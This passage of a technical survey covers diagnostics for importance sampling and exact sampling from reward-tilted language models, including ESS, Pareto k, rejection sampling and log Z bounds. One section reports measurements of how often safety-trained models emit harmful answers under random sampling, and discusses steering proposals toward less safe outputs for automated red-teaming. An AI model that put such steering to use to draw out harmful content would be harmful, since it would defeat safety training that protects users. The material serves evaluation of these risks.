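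The problem is where the draws come from, not the ESS formula. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) estimated ESS from a million configurations drawn from the target itself and found it close to zero for every model in the hardest part of the parameter range.

Choosing the proposal with the highest ESS can therefore mean choosing the worst one. The table adds a third proposal to the example, a fine-tuned model that has learned to write C answers but gets the proportions wrong. Each row shows a typical run of 1,000 draws.

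| Proposal | Draws from A, B, C | ESS | Ẑ | Target share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target without C | 750, 250, 0 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 67% |
| Base model | 900, 100, 0 | 800 | 1.2 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 500, 100, 400 | 766 | 3.6 | 0% |

The only proposal that covers the target has the lowest ESS. A training loop or hyperparameter search that maximizes ESS on the proposal's own draws would choose either of the others over it.

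Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use ESS in such a loop for a different goal. They train a copy of a language model to produce a rare event more often, and use ESS to decide how strongly to hold the copy near the original. They call ESS a diagnostic of *observed* weight stability, and warn that the training pressure can concentrate the copy on a few easily found ways of producing the event. If the copy stops producing the event in the other ways entirely, ESS computed on its samples does not fall.

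### Weight variance, the largest share and Pareto k

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result about stopping rules based on estimated variance. Suppose a user knows Z, estimates the variance of Ẑ/Z from the run, and stops when the estimate falls below a tolerance ε. Their Theorem 2.1 shows that for every ε there is a sample size of at most

ε^(−2) · 2^(1 + ε^(−3))

at which the rule is satisfied with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size depends only on ε and is the same for every target and every proposal. A valid rule can't have this property, because harder problems need more draws without limit.

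The theorem has no direct practical use, because at ε = 0.1 the bound is about 2·10^303 draws and the guaranteed probability is only 60%. Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether a realistic bound exists. They also have no proof for diagnostics that divide by the estimated mean weight, as ESS does, though they suspect these may have the same problem.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's numerical example can be read as a reward tilt on very simple texts. The base model writes 100 fair coin flips, the reward is the number of heads, and β is log(7/3), or about 0.85. Under the target, each flip lands heads with probability 0.7. The forward KL is 8.2, which corresponds to about 3,700 draws, and 1 + χ² is about 2.8 million. They ran up to a million draws and plotted the estimated standard deviation of Ẑ/Z against its actual error. The estimate stayed fairly small throughout and was misleading about convergence.

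ESS does much better in this example. In a typical run of 1,000 draws, the highest count is 65 or 66 heads, while the target's average is 70. Ẑ is between a fifth and a third of Z, and the estimated standard deviation is only about a tenth of Z. But most of the total weight is on a few texts, and the ESS is in single digits. The largest share of the total weight held by one text, averaged over 500 repeats at each sample size, also showed that small samples had not converged. These diagnostics work here because the weights increase gradually with each extra head, so the heaviest texts in the run are a sign that heavier ones exist. In the three-region example, no text has a weight between 3 and 240,000, so a run can miss the heaviest texts without any such sign.

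Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own largest-share criterion that has the same kind of gap. The target puts half its probability on the last number in a list. If the list runs to one million, 1,000 draws from the uniform proposal have a 0.1% chance of including that number, and the expected largest share is about 0.2%, well under the suggested threshold of 1%. Averaging over more runs would not reveal the problem, because the exact expected value is below the threshold.

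Region C narrowly fails the same test only because it is less rare. A region with a dominant weight adds about n·q(R) to the expected share, where q(R) is the proposal's probability of reaching it. The criterion therefore tends to pass when the run is most inadequate, at less than a hundredth of the length needed to reach the region.

Yao and colleagues describe Pareto k as a local diagnostic. In their example, the target has two separate normal components, centred at 0 and 3, with 80% and 20% of the probability. A single normal distribution fitted by minimizing the reverse KL converges to one of them. The weights are then nearly constant over the draws, at 0.8 or 0.2 times Z depending on which one, and k is 0.

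Even the exact k, from an infinite number of draws, would be 0 in this example, because the missing component gives the weights a lognormal tail. A k of 0 guarantees that the moments are finite, but they can still be too large for any feasible run. If the fit settles on the larger component, 1 + χ² is more than 10^18, whether the stated component width of 0.2 is a variance or a standard deviation.

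Yao and colleagues suggest that a forward KL estimated from the smoothed weights could expose the missing component. The estimate uses the same draws, so it fails in the same way. In the typical run of the three-region example, the estimate (the weighted average of log w minus log Ẑ) is 0.09 nats, while the true forward KL is 7.07 nats. In the run that reproduces the target without C, the estimate is exactly zero.

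Elvira and colleagues would like a version of ESS that also depends on the positions of the draws and is higher when they are further apart. Such a measure would be low for a resampled set made of many copies of one text. But it would be high for a run with varied answers from A and B, since the distances between those texts contain no information about C.

### What ESS and Pareto k do catch

ESS responds strongly when the sampler reaches every region in the wrong proportions. If the proposal is exact within each region, the weights are constant within regions and differ between them, and the true ESS fraction is

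1 / Σ σ(R)²/q(R),

where the sum runs over regions. A region with 40% of the target and 1% of the proposal contributes 16 to the sum, which keeps the ESS fraction below 6.25%.

The samplers that Xu built to test this choose each region with probability proportional to its target share raised to a power τ. The proportions are correct at τ = 1, equal across regions at τ = 0, and strongly skewed towards the largest regions at τ = 3. Some samplers also drop the quarter of regions with the smallest target shares. The two targets are a mixture with 8 regions and Many-Well with 32. The two middle columns show how much target probability the sampler under-represents in regions it reaches, and how much lies in regions it never enters.

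| Target and sampler | Under-represented | Never entered | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, τ = 0 | 18.0% | 0 | 0.843 |
| Mixture, τ = 3 | 23.5% | 0 | 0.498 |
| Mixture, τ = 1, regions dropped | 0 | 10.4% | 1.000 |
| Many-Well, τ = 0.5 | 29.7% | 0 | 0.621 |
| Many-Well, τ = 0 | 63.7% | 0 | 0.144 |
| Many-Well, τ = 3 | 54.0% | 0 | 0.013 |
| Many-Well, τ = 0, regions dropped | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.190 |

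Dropping regions doesn't lower the ESS when the proportions among the remaining regions are right. On Many-Well with τ = 0, dropping the lightest regions even raises it, from 0.144 to 0.190. Wrong proportions generally do lower the ESS, but the size of the drop doesn't reliably show how much probability is misplaced. On Many-Well, the sampler with τ = 3 has less misplaced probability than the one with τ = 0, but its ESS is eleven times lower. A sampler that favours large regions rarely draws from the small ones, and the few draws it does take there get very large weights.

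The sample ESS can reveal an under-represented region only if some draws land in it. For N draws to have a 95% chance of including the region, the proposal must reach it with probability of at least about 3/N per draw, which is 0.3% for 1,000 draws and nearly 5% for 64. Below these levels, the sample ESS is usually computed as if the region did not exist, even though the true ESS is very low.

Yao and colleagues argue, as a second defence, that a missing mode in one dimension typically comes with a large mismatch in the joint distribution, which k̂ detects. Their evidence comes from a model that classifies leukaemia samples from 7,129 genetic measurements on 72 patients. A normal approximation missed one of the two modes in the distribution of a single parameter, and k̂ was 9.8, far above any acceptable value.

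The defence is plausible for flawed approximations in many dimensions, since an approximation too simple to represent two modes will usually be wrong elsewhere too. But the missing mode may not have caused the high k̂ in the leukaemia model. The approximation had to fit thousands of parameters with complicated dependencies, and the mismatch could have produced a high k̂ on its own. Xu's trained flows are a counterexample to the corresponding argument for ESS. They are flexible enough to fit the components they cover, and their weights vary little.

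A fine-tuned language model that no longer uses a strategy will often also have changed token probabilities throughout its other answers. Over several hundred tokens, these changes accumulate and may reduce ESS to a few draws or push k̂ above its cut-off. The warning is correct, but it is caused by these changes rather than by the missing strategy. If the user then brings the model closer to the target on the answers it still writes, the warning will disappear and the strategy will still be missing.

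### Regions out of reach and regions reached too rarely

Xu distinguishes *lost support*, where the sampler never enters some regions, from *misallocated weight*, where it enters some regions too rarely. With lost support, the expected value of Ẑ is Z times the share of the target that the sampler can reach, however long the run is. With misallocated weight, Ẑ converges to Z as the run gets longer.

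In practice, whether a run can distinguish the base model from the proposal without C depends on its length. Xu counts a region as unvisited when no draw lands in it, and notes that with 40,000 draws a region that gets 0.001% of the sampler's output looks the same as an empty one. Region C has this probability under the base model, so about two thirds of runs of that length would miss it. The base model and the proposal without C therefore look alike in most runs of 40,000 draws, but drawing more samples can fix the problem only for the base model.

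Which texts a proposal q must be able to reach depends on the quantity being estimated. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the condition for an average of f(x) under a language model p: q(x) > 0 wherever p(x)·|f(x)| > 0. A proposal therefore needs to reach only region B to estimate B's contribution to Z, but it has to reach every text to estimate Z, because exp(β·r) is never zero. B's share is the ratio of the two, so its estimate is also wrong if the proposal cannot reach some other region.

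**Truncated vocabularies.** Several common decoding settings make texts unreachable. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines four of them:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens at each step.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes p.
- Min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.
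- ε-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its step probabilities, so a text with a single excluded token has probability zero.

Suppose a truncation setting removes 2% of the base model's probability at each step. Over 200 tokens, the texts it can still produce hold 0.98^200, or 1.8%, of the base model's probability. Every draw has the same ratio p0(x)/q(x) = 0.018, so the truncation adds no variation to the weights and doesn't affect ESS or k̂. If the intended target uses the full base model, the estimate of Z can be far too low without either diagnostic showing it.

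One check for this loss takes little computation. At β = 0 the target is the base model and Z is 1, so the average of p0(x)/q(x) over the draws, without the reward factor, estimates the total base-model probability of the reachable texts. An average well below 1 means either that truncation has removed much of the base model or that the draws rarely reach some large part of it. The average can still be near 1 when a small region is missing. If a setting made only region C unreachable, the average would fall from 1 to 0.99999.

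*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) acknowledges that it is very hard to tell which kinds of sequences truncation forbids. It also finds that top-p decoding cuts too much where the model is confident about the next token. This could matter for a region like C, because an unusual argument may begin with an unlikely token where the routine continuation is nearly certain.

A sampler that stops at 2,000 tokens can't produce a complete argument of 3,000. If the proposal is the base model, the fraction of draws cut off at the limit estimates the base model's probability of producing longer texts. That probability may be small even if longer texts hold most of the target's probability. If the user gives unfinished texts a weight of zero, Ẑ estimates the partition function over texts that fit the limit. If the user scores them as though they were finished, the weights correspond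 to a different target, which counts fragments as complete answers.

A language model without truncation gives every token a positive probability, so it can reach any text within its length limit. Its samples can still miss a region that it reaches very rarely. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when an event's probability is small enough, an empirical estimate will almost certainly be zero.

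The five safety-trained models tested in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) contain many such regions. The test used 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A classifier judged the answers, so some of the rarest cases may be its errors.

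For 26% of requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 draws, which shows only that the probability of one is probably below about 0.03%. If a reward tilt favoured harmful answers strongly enough, as in automated red-teaming, a region that small could hold most of the target's probability.

To guard against lost support, Angell and colleagues use a proposal that samples each token from the original model with probability α and from a steered, less safe model with probability 1 − α. Any α above zero makes the forward KL finite. But the guarantee is weak for long texts, because it ensures only that the proposal's probability q(x) for a text x of T tokens is at least α^T times the original model's probability. At α = 0.1 and T = 100, that factor is 10^(−100).

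Mixing whole texts gives a much stronger guarantee. If the sampler picks the base model with probability α and the other model otherwise, then uses that model for the whole text, q(x) is at least α·p0(x) for every text, whatever its length. The weights must use the probability under the mixture, so every text has to be scored with both models. The weight of a text x then cannot exceed exp(β·r(x))/α. With α = 0.1 in the three-region example, the sampler produces at least one C answer per million draws on average. This rules out lost support, but nearly every run of 1,000 draws will still contain no C answers unless the other model writes them too.

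## Checking against exact target samples

An exact target sample lands in a region with probability equal to that region's share of the target, however rarely the proposal goes there. In the three-region example, C holds two thirds of the target, so three exact target samples all miss it with probability (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, while 1,000 base-model draws all miss it with probability 99 in 100. Exact target samples are hard to get, though. For text there are a few methods, each limited to certain kinds of target.

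### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns proposal draws into exact target samples, provided that the user knows a number M that no weight exceeds.

1. Draw a text x from the proposal q.
2. Accept it with probability w(x)/M, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat until enough texts have passed.

The probability of drawing x and then accepting it is q(x)·w(x)/M, which equals p0(x)·exp(β·r(x))/M. This is proportional to σ(x), so the accepted texts follow the target exactly. Summing over all texts gives an acceptance rate of Z/M.

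When the base model is the proposal and the reward can't exceed r_max, M is exp(β·r_max). With a pass/fail reward, M is 1 and the procedure keeps only the texts that pass. Zhao and colleagues also use M = 1 when the weight is a classifier's probability that a text is toxic. By Jensen's inequality, one exact sample takes at most exp(β·(r_max − m)) draws on average, where m is the base model's mean reward. For a reward between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, that is at most about 148 draws at β = 10 and 22,000 at β = 20. With a bounded reward and a moderate tilt, a user can often draw a few dozen exact samples per prompt.

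The three-region example needs many more draws. M is 240,000 and Z is 3.6, so rejection sampling accepts about 1 draw in 67,000, and three exact samples take about 200,000 draws. It keeps every C answer, one B answer in 80,000 and one A answer in 240,000. Two thirds of the accepted texts come from C, or one C answer per 100,000 draws, which is the same rate at which the base model writes them. Rejection sampling therefore saves no compute, but it adds a stopping rule, because with M at 240,000 a run usually has to continue far beyond the 1,000 draws at which the ESS already looked adequate.

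The bound has to hold for every possible text, including texts no run has produced. A user who set M to 3, the largest weight in the typical run, would accept 40% of the draws and get A and B answers in a ratio of 75 to 25, with one C answer in 40,000.

Fine-tuned proposals rarely come with a provable bound on their weights. The fine-tuned model in the previous section, which writes 50% A, 10% B and 40% C, has weights of at most 6. Rejection sampling from it would yield an exact sample every 1.7 draws on average, but the user would have to know that bound in advance. Drawing each whole text from the base model with probability α, and from the fine-tuned model otherwise, guarantees a bound of exp(β·r_max)/α. This is larger than the base model's own bound, so rejection sampling is slower than with the base model alone.

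Exact sampling also takes more computation when the tilt is stronger. Zhao and colleagues state that they can't generate exact samples once they raise the classifier's probability to the tenth power. Rejection sampling is still valid there, because the tenth power of a probability is at most 1. But the acceptance rate can fall as low as the tenth power of its earlier value, so a rate of 1% could become 10^(−20).

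### Rejection sampling without a bound

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021), revised in 2022 as *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, describes *quasi-rejection sampling*. This method accepts a draw with probability min(1, w(x)/M) for any M the user chooses, even if M is not a true bound on the weights. The accepted texts follow a distribution proportional to min(p0(x)·exp(β·r(x)), M·q(x)), which gives too little probability to texts whose weights exceed M.

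The paper's main theorem bounds the *total variation distance* between the target σ and the sampler's output, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts. This distance is at most σ(w > M), the target probability of texts with weights above M. Capping the weights can only lower the partition function, so after normalization every text with a weight of at most M has at least its target probability. The target probability can therefore exceed the output probability only for texts with weights above M. A larger M brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate.

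Eikema and colleagues estimate the distance, the bound and the acceptance rate from the same importance weights as Ẑ. In one experiment, the target is biographies of scientists, half of them women. The base model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, writes about scientists 1.8% of the time and about female scientists 0.14% of the time. With a fine-tuned proposal and an acceptance rate of 1 in 10, 99.7% of the sampler's biographies were about scientists and 44.8% were about women, with an estimated distance of 0.27. At 1 in 1,000, the shares were 99.8% and 49.5%.

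These estimates cannot detect a region that the proposal's draws never enter. In the three-region example with M = 3, the output misses nearly all of region C, and the true distance is 0.67. A typical run of 1,000 draws contains no weight above 3, so the estimated distance and the estimated bound are both exactly zero. Eikema and colleagues show that when the proposal cannot reach part of the target, the true bound levels off at that part's probability as M grows. The estimated bound still falls to zero.

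The paper's own tasks allow an independent check that needs little extra sampling. Given the reported base rates, the target must weight a female scientist's biography about 12 times as heavily as another scientist's. Rejection sampling from the base model would accept about 0.28% of draws, or one in 360, so thirty exact samples would take about 11,000 draws. The paper used a million for its estimates. In a second task, GPT-2 must produce texts that contain the word "Wikileaks", which it writes about once in 10,000 draws. The million base-model draws in that experiment should include about 100 exact samples, which could be used to test whether the fine-tuned proposal had stopped producing some kind of Wikileaks text.

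### Texts that come with their own target

Infilling, where a model writes a passage that must lead into a given ending, gives exact samples without rejection. Zhao and colleagues take the method from earlier work on bidirectional Monte Carlo.

1. Draw a text from the base model and cut it into a beginning x and an ending o.
2. The probability of this pair is p0(x)·p0(o | x).
3. The same probability equals p0(o)·σ(x | o), where σ(x | o) is the distribution of beginnings given that ending.
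4. So x is an exact sample from σ(x | o).

The posterior p0(x | o) is a reward tilt of p0(x) with β = 1, reward log p0(o | x) and partition function p0(o). Generating x and then o from the base model gives both a target, defined by o, and one exact sample from it, x.

However, the user can't choose the ending and gets only one exact sample for each, because the next generation will almost always end differently. The base model will practically never write a particular rare ending, such as a specific harmful sentence. The results therefore describe the sampler's average performance over endings that the base model tends to write. Pooling over endings restores some of the power to detect misses. If a sampler misses a tenth of the target on every ending, 30 endings with one exact beginning each have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss.

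In principle, the trick extends to any bounded reward. Suppose we draw a text x from the base model and flip a coin that lands heads with probability exp(β·r(x))/M. If it lands heads, x is an exact sample from σ. If it lands tails, x is an exact sample from the distribution proportional to p0(x)·(1 − exp(β·r(x))/M), which in the three-region example is almost identical to the base model. Repeating this until the coin lands heads is rejection sampling, and takes the same amount of compute.

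### How many exact samples expose a region

If a missed region has target share s, then n exact samples all fall outside it with probability (1 − s)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one sample in the region, you need about 3/s samples. The last column of the table gives the computation required at the example's acceptance rate of 1 in 67,000.

| Target share of the region | Exact samples needed | Base-model draws |
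|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3 | 200,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 330,000 |
| 25% | 11 | 730,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 1.9 million |
| 5% | 59 | 3.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | 20 million |

The second column does not depend on text length or on how rarely the proposal reaches the region. It also applies to all unvisited regions combined. If 29 exact samples all land in regions that the run visited, then with 95% confidence the unvisited regions hold less than about 10% of the target probability.

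*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026), a paper on neural samplers for physical systems, uses this kind of check. It draws a small reference set independently of the sampler and reports how much of the set the sampler covers, along with the ESS. The paper warns that a sampler with high coverage can still sample the regions it reaches in the wrong proportions, an error that ESS tends to catch.

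Exact samples can also expose a missed region that the user never named. The user can compute each exact sample's weight under the proposal and compare it with the weights in the run. In the example, an exact C sample has a weight of 240,000, while the typical run's largest weight is 3 and its total weight is 1,200. If an exact sample's weight exceeds the run's total, drawing that text once would have more than doubled Ẑ, so the run's estimates can't be trusted. The fraction of exact samples heavier than the run's largest weight is also an unbiased estimate of the bound in Eikema and colleagues' theorem, with M set to that largest weight, and unlike an estimate from the proposal's own draws, it can reflect regions the run missed.

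A missed region nearly always contains texts with large weights. If its target share is s and the proposal reaches it with probability ε, the proposal's draws there have average weight Z·s/ε. A run of 1,000 draws is unlikely to miss a region unless ε is below about 0.003, so if it misses a region with a tenth of the target, the average weight there is probably above 33 times Z. Such a weight is obvious if the run's weights are all close to Z, but it may not stand out if they already vary by a factor of thousands, and region labels are then the better test.

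### Forward KL and forward ESS

Exact target samples allow a direct estimate of the forward KL, which is the average of log w under the target minus log Z. In the example, this is 8.35 − 1.28 = 7.07 nats, the value given earlier.

Comparing two proposals by forward KL doesn't require Z. The base-model probability and the reward of an exact sample are the same for both, so the difference in forward KL is the average difference in log q(x) over the exact samples. By this measure, the fine-tuned proposal that writes 40% C answers is 6.9 nats better than the base model, although its ESS in a typical run is slightly lower.

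ESS has a version computed under the target as well. The average weight under σ, divided by Z, equals 1 + χ², so the true ESS fraction is Z divided by that average. Z can come from the exact samples too, because the average of 1/w under the target is 1/Z. *SE(3) Equivariant Augmented Coupling Flows* (2023) uses this *forward ESS*, which as a fraction of the number of samples is

1 / [(mean of w) × (mean of 1/w)].

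With one exact sample from A and two from C, the formula gives 0.0019%, close to the true 0.002%. But when all the exact samples come from one region, their weights are equal and the formula returns 100%. In the example, this happens with probability 31% for three samples, and in most of those cases all three are C answers, which the sampler missed. Replacing the estimate of Z with the Ẑ from the sampler's own run avoids this misleading result. Three C samples then give 240,000/1.2 = 200,000, and the reciprocal is an ESS fraction of 0.0005%. That is too low by a factor of about four, but it still leads the user to the right decision.

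Work on continuous targets has relied on such measures for several years. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) uses forward ESS to detect mode collapse, in which a sampler misses whole regions of the target, for a simulated particle that can sit in either of two wells. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a large comparison of samplers, recommends criteria averaged over the target for the same purpose. The particle study got its target samples from a long simulation designed to cross between the wells. A general-purpose chain of small edits to a text is not designed to cross between regions, so it can stay in one just as the original sampler did.

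### Bounds on log Z from both sides

Computing either KL divergence requires log Z. Zhao and colleagues bound it from below with ordinary runs and from above with runs that contain an exact target sample. The derivation for importance sampling is short.

1. An ordinary run draws K texts independently from q. Write Q for its probability, the product of the q(x) of all K texts.
2. A *planted run* picks one of the K positions at random, puts an exact target sample there and fills the others from q. Its probability is S = (1/K)·Σ σ(xᵢ)·(product of q over the other texts).
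3. Taking Q out of the sum gives S = Q·(1/K)·Σ σ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), which is Q·Ẑ/Z.
4. Therefore log Ẑ = log Z + log(S/Q) for every possible set of K texts.
5. Averaged over ordinary runs, log Ẑ is log Z − KL(Q‖S). Averaged over planted runs, it is log Z + KL(S‖Q).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. With one particle, Q is the proposal and S is the target, and the gaps between log Z and the two bounds are the reverse and forward KL, respectively. The table gives the exact expected bounds for the base model in the three-region example, where log Z is 1.28.

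| Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 8.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

With one particle, the gaps are 1.17 and 7.07, which are the KL divergences found earlier. With 1,000 particles, a typical run has an ESS of 80%, but the bounds are still 3.5 nats apart.

A particle sampler needs more care, because resampling could delete the exact text. Zhao and colleagues guarantee it one place at every step:

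1. Pick a random position for the exact text and feed it in one token at a time. All other particles draw their tokens from the proposal.
2. Weight every particle in the usual way, including the exact one.
3. At each resampling, pick a new random position and copy the exact text into it. The remaining K − 1 positions choose their parents by weight as usual, so they may copy the exact text as well.
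4. Compute Ẑ as the usual product of mean weights.

The same cancellation then applies. In an ordinary run, the probability of the exact text's lineage is the product of its proposal probabilities and its share of the total weight at each step. The planted run replaces these factors with σ(x) and a factor of 1/K per step. In the ratio S/Q, the exact text's proposal probabilities and incremental weights multiply to p0(x)·exp(β·r(x)), because the prefix scores cancel from one step to the next, so the ratio is again Ẑ/Z.

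If the user picks one text from the final particles in proportion to their weights, the reverse KL between that text's distribution and the target is at most the lower gap, and the forward KL is at most the upper gap. If the bounds are close together, the distribution of returned texts is therefore close to the target in both KL directions.

Each bound holds only in expectation, so a single planted run can fall on the wrong side of the true value. In the example with 1,000 particles, a planted run gives about 5.5 if the exact sample is a C answer. If it is an A or B answer, which happens a third of the time, the result is about 0.18, well below the true 1.28 and indistinguishable from an ordinary run. One exact sample is enough to compute the estimate, as Zhao and colleagues stress, but an A or B sample reveals nothing about region C.

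The bounds can stay close together even when the proposal almost never reaches a small region of the target. Suppose the proposal matches the target everywhere except in a region with a tenth of the target's probability, which it reaches once in 100,000 draws. With 1,000 particles, the two expected bounds are only a quarter of a nat apart. The individual planted runs reveal the problem better than their average, so plotting them separately is useful. About one in ten gives a value near 2.4 nats above log Z, while the others are just below it. The counts in the table of shares above apply to the number of planted runs.

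### Results on small models

Zhao and colleagues tested these tools in 2024 on two small models and texts of 10 to 20 tokens, so the results show how the method behaves but are weak evidence about current systems. The first experiment targeted 10-token continuations from TinyStories, a model of children's stories, that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling from the base model could need hundreds of thousands of draws per exact sample. Each point on the curves averages 20 runs, and each run included a different exact sample.

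Importance sampling from the base model, with up to 2,048 draws, generally produced no text that met the threshold. Its lower bound stayed near −36 because the code adds 10^(−16) to every weight to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This constant also makes ESS misleading, since a run with no acceptable text has K equal weights and so an ESS of K. The upper bound was loose because the exact sample always has a weight of 1, so Ẑ in a planted run is at least 1/K. At 2,048 draws the bound therefore can't fall below −7.6, whereas an acceptance rate of one in a few hundred thousand implies a log Z of about −12 or −13.

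The base-model proposal eventually reached tight bounds when combined with resampling and twist functions (learned estimates used to score prefixes). Building the twist functions into the proposal gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

The second set of experiments measured how far single draws from different proposals were from the target. "Contrastive" is the proposal built from the paper's own twists, which are trained to distinguish target prefixes from the sampler's. DPG (distributional policy gradient) uses importance weights to fine-tune a proposal to reduce the forward KL. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here reduces the reverse KL. The targets were toxic 20-token stories from TinyStories, one-star reviews from GPT-2 Medium, and 15-token infillings from TinyStories.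 All values are in nats.

| Proposal | Toxicity, reverse / forward KL | Sentiment, reverse / forward KL | Infilling, reverse / forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On toxicity, PPO has the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL, the pattern expected from a proposal that neglects part of the target. The infilling results show this pattern more strongly, since PPO beats the contrastive proposal on reverse KL but is 5 nats worse on forward KL. On sentiment, PPO is worst in both directions and its uncertainty is large (±0.31 and ±0.20), so those results give little evidence about neglected regions. None of the experiments identifies which regions are neglected, and a forward KL of 1.3 could come from one missing kind of story or from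 small errors everywhere.

Even for such short texts, collecting the 2,000 exact samples used for the toxicity figures took several hours. For toxicity and sentiment, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z once per task from 500-particle bounds and used that estimate for every method. An error in it would shift all the reverse KLs one way and all the forward KLs the other. The rankings within each column would stay the same, but comparisons between reverse and forward KLs would be distorted.

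Proposals normally learn from approximate target samples, which are drawn using the sampler's own weights and so can't include regions the sampler has missed. Training on the same number of exact samples instead reduced DPG's forward KL on toxicity from 2.48 to 1.50, and the contrastive proposal's from 3.22 to 2.68. On sentiment, DPG improved from 0.69 to 0.58, while the contrastive proposal went from 0.60 to 0.64. Exact samples took much longer to generate, and Zhao and colleagues consider training on them impractical.

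### Later benchmarks with a known target

Later work on text samplers has mostly done without planted runs. Loula and colleagues, for example, estimate only the lower bound. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) objects that the estimates of Z in work like Zhao and colleagues' are guaranteed to be tight only if the particle sampler is already accurate. Loose bounds are still valid, but the user may be unable to tell whether the problem is the sampler or the number of particles.

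That paper instead evaluates samplers on *prompt switching*, where the base model is a language model under one prompt and the target is the same model under another. This is a reward tilt with β = 1, where the reward is a text's log probability under the target prompt minus its log probability under the base prompt. The target is already normalized, so Z is exactly 1, and each exact target sample takes one ordinary generation. The forward KL, the forward ESS and a coverage test with 299 samples therefore take little compute. A developer can use the task to test whether a sampler tends to lose regions of the target at a given number of particles, and how much the prompts must differ before it does. The results do not automatically carry over to a reward model, because the texts it weights most heavily may be much rarer under the base model than any that a change of prompt favors.

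## Checking when no target samples exist

With an ordinary reward model and a strong tilt, drawing exact target samples usually takes too much compute, and results from a substitute task such as prompt switching may not carry over. The remaining checks use the draws already made, more draws, draws from other proposals, or texts found by deliberate search. The table lists them in order of the resources they need, from least to most.

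| Check | Extra work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from zero hits | None | How often the proposal could still be writing a named region |
| Longer run | More draws | Any region that the proposal reaches more than about 3 times in n draws |
| Other proposals | One run each, plus scoring by every model in a mixture | A region that one proposal reaches and another misses |
| Tilt raised in steps | One run per step | Regions linked to the base model's usual texts by intermediate ones |
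| Deliberate search | A search and a special proposal for each region | The target share of a named region |

### What a finished run rules out

A run of n independent draws has a 95% chance of including text from a region that the proposal reaches with probability 3/n. If 1,000 draws contain no text from a region, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the proposal reaches it less than about 0.3% of the time. The user has to name the region before looking at the draws. For 20 named regions at once, the bound rises to 6/n. The bound doesn't hold for particles that share ancestors, because their texts are not independent.

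When the base model is the proposal, a region contributes at most its base probability times its largest weight to Z. If the user knows only that weights can reach 240,000, a region with a base probability of 0.3% could contribute 720, compared with the 1.2 found elsewhere in the run. The region could then hold 99.8% of the target, so the bound on its base probability barely limits its share of the target.

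To limit a region to a target share s, the run needs about

n = 3·w_max·(1 − s) / (s·Ẑ)

draws without a hit, where w_max is the largest possible weight and Ẑ comes from the regions the run did visit. Limiting region C to 10% of the target takes about 5.4 million draws. The base model writes a C answer about once in 100,000 draws, so a run of that length would contain about 54 of them, and the user would find the region rather than rule it out.

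Checking is much easier when the reward is bounded and the tilt is moderate. For rewards between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, showing that a region holds at most 10% of the target's probability takes at most about 330 draws at β = 5, 4,000 at β = 10 and 600,000 at β = 20. Rejection sampling needs about as many draws to produce 29 exact samples, so a user can also apply the rejection step to the same draws, which covers regions that nobody named in advance.

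### Why counting unseen texts fails

The *Good–Turing estimate* can be computed without naming regions if each distinct string counts as its own kind, but it then can't show whether a sampler of long texts has missed part of the target. It estimates the total probability of everything not yet drawn as the fraction of draws whose kind occurred exactly once. A particular 200-token answer typically has a probability far below 10^(−50), so in practice no string repeats, and the estimate is 100% for both an exact sampler and one that has lost most of the target.

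Published applications group the texts first. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) groups a model's answers by meaning and estimates that the unseen probability shrinks by about 2·N₂/n² per draw, where N₂ is the number of groups seen exactly twice in n draws. With 20 groups seen once and 10 seen twice in 1,000 draws, the unseen probability is about 2%, and 100 more draws would reduce it to about 1.8%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by wording separates paraphrases and so inflates the number of groups seen once. Its curves from such groups are therefore upper bounds on how much is still new.

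Grouping makes the estimate informative about the proposal, but not about the target. In a typical run of the three-region example, no region occurs exactly once, so the estimated unseen probability is zero. That is nearly correct for the base model, which puts only 0.001% of its output in the unseen region C, but C holds 67% of the target probability.

Weighting the count corrects this only on average. The total weight of all draws that are alone in their region, divided by n, has an expected value of almost exactly 2.4, C's contribution to Z. But 99 runs in 100 give 0, and nearly all the others give 240.

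### Longer runs

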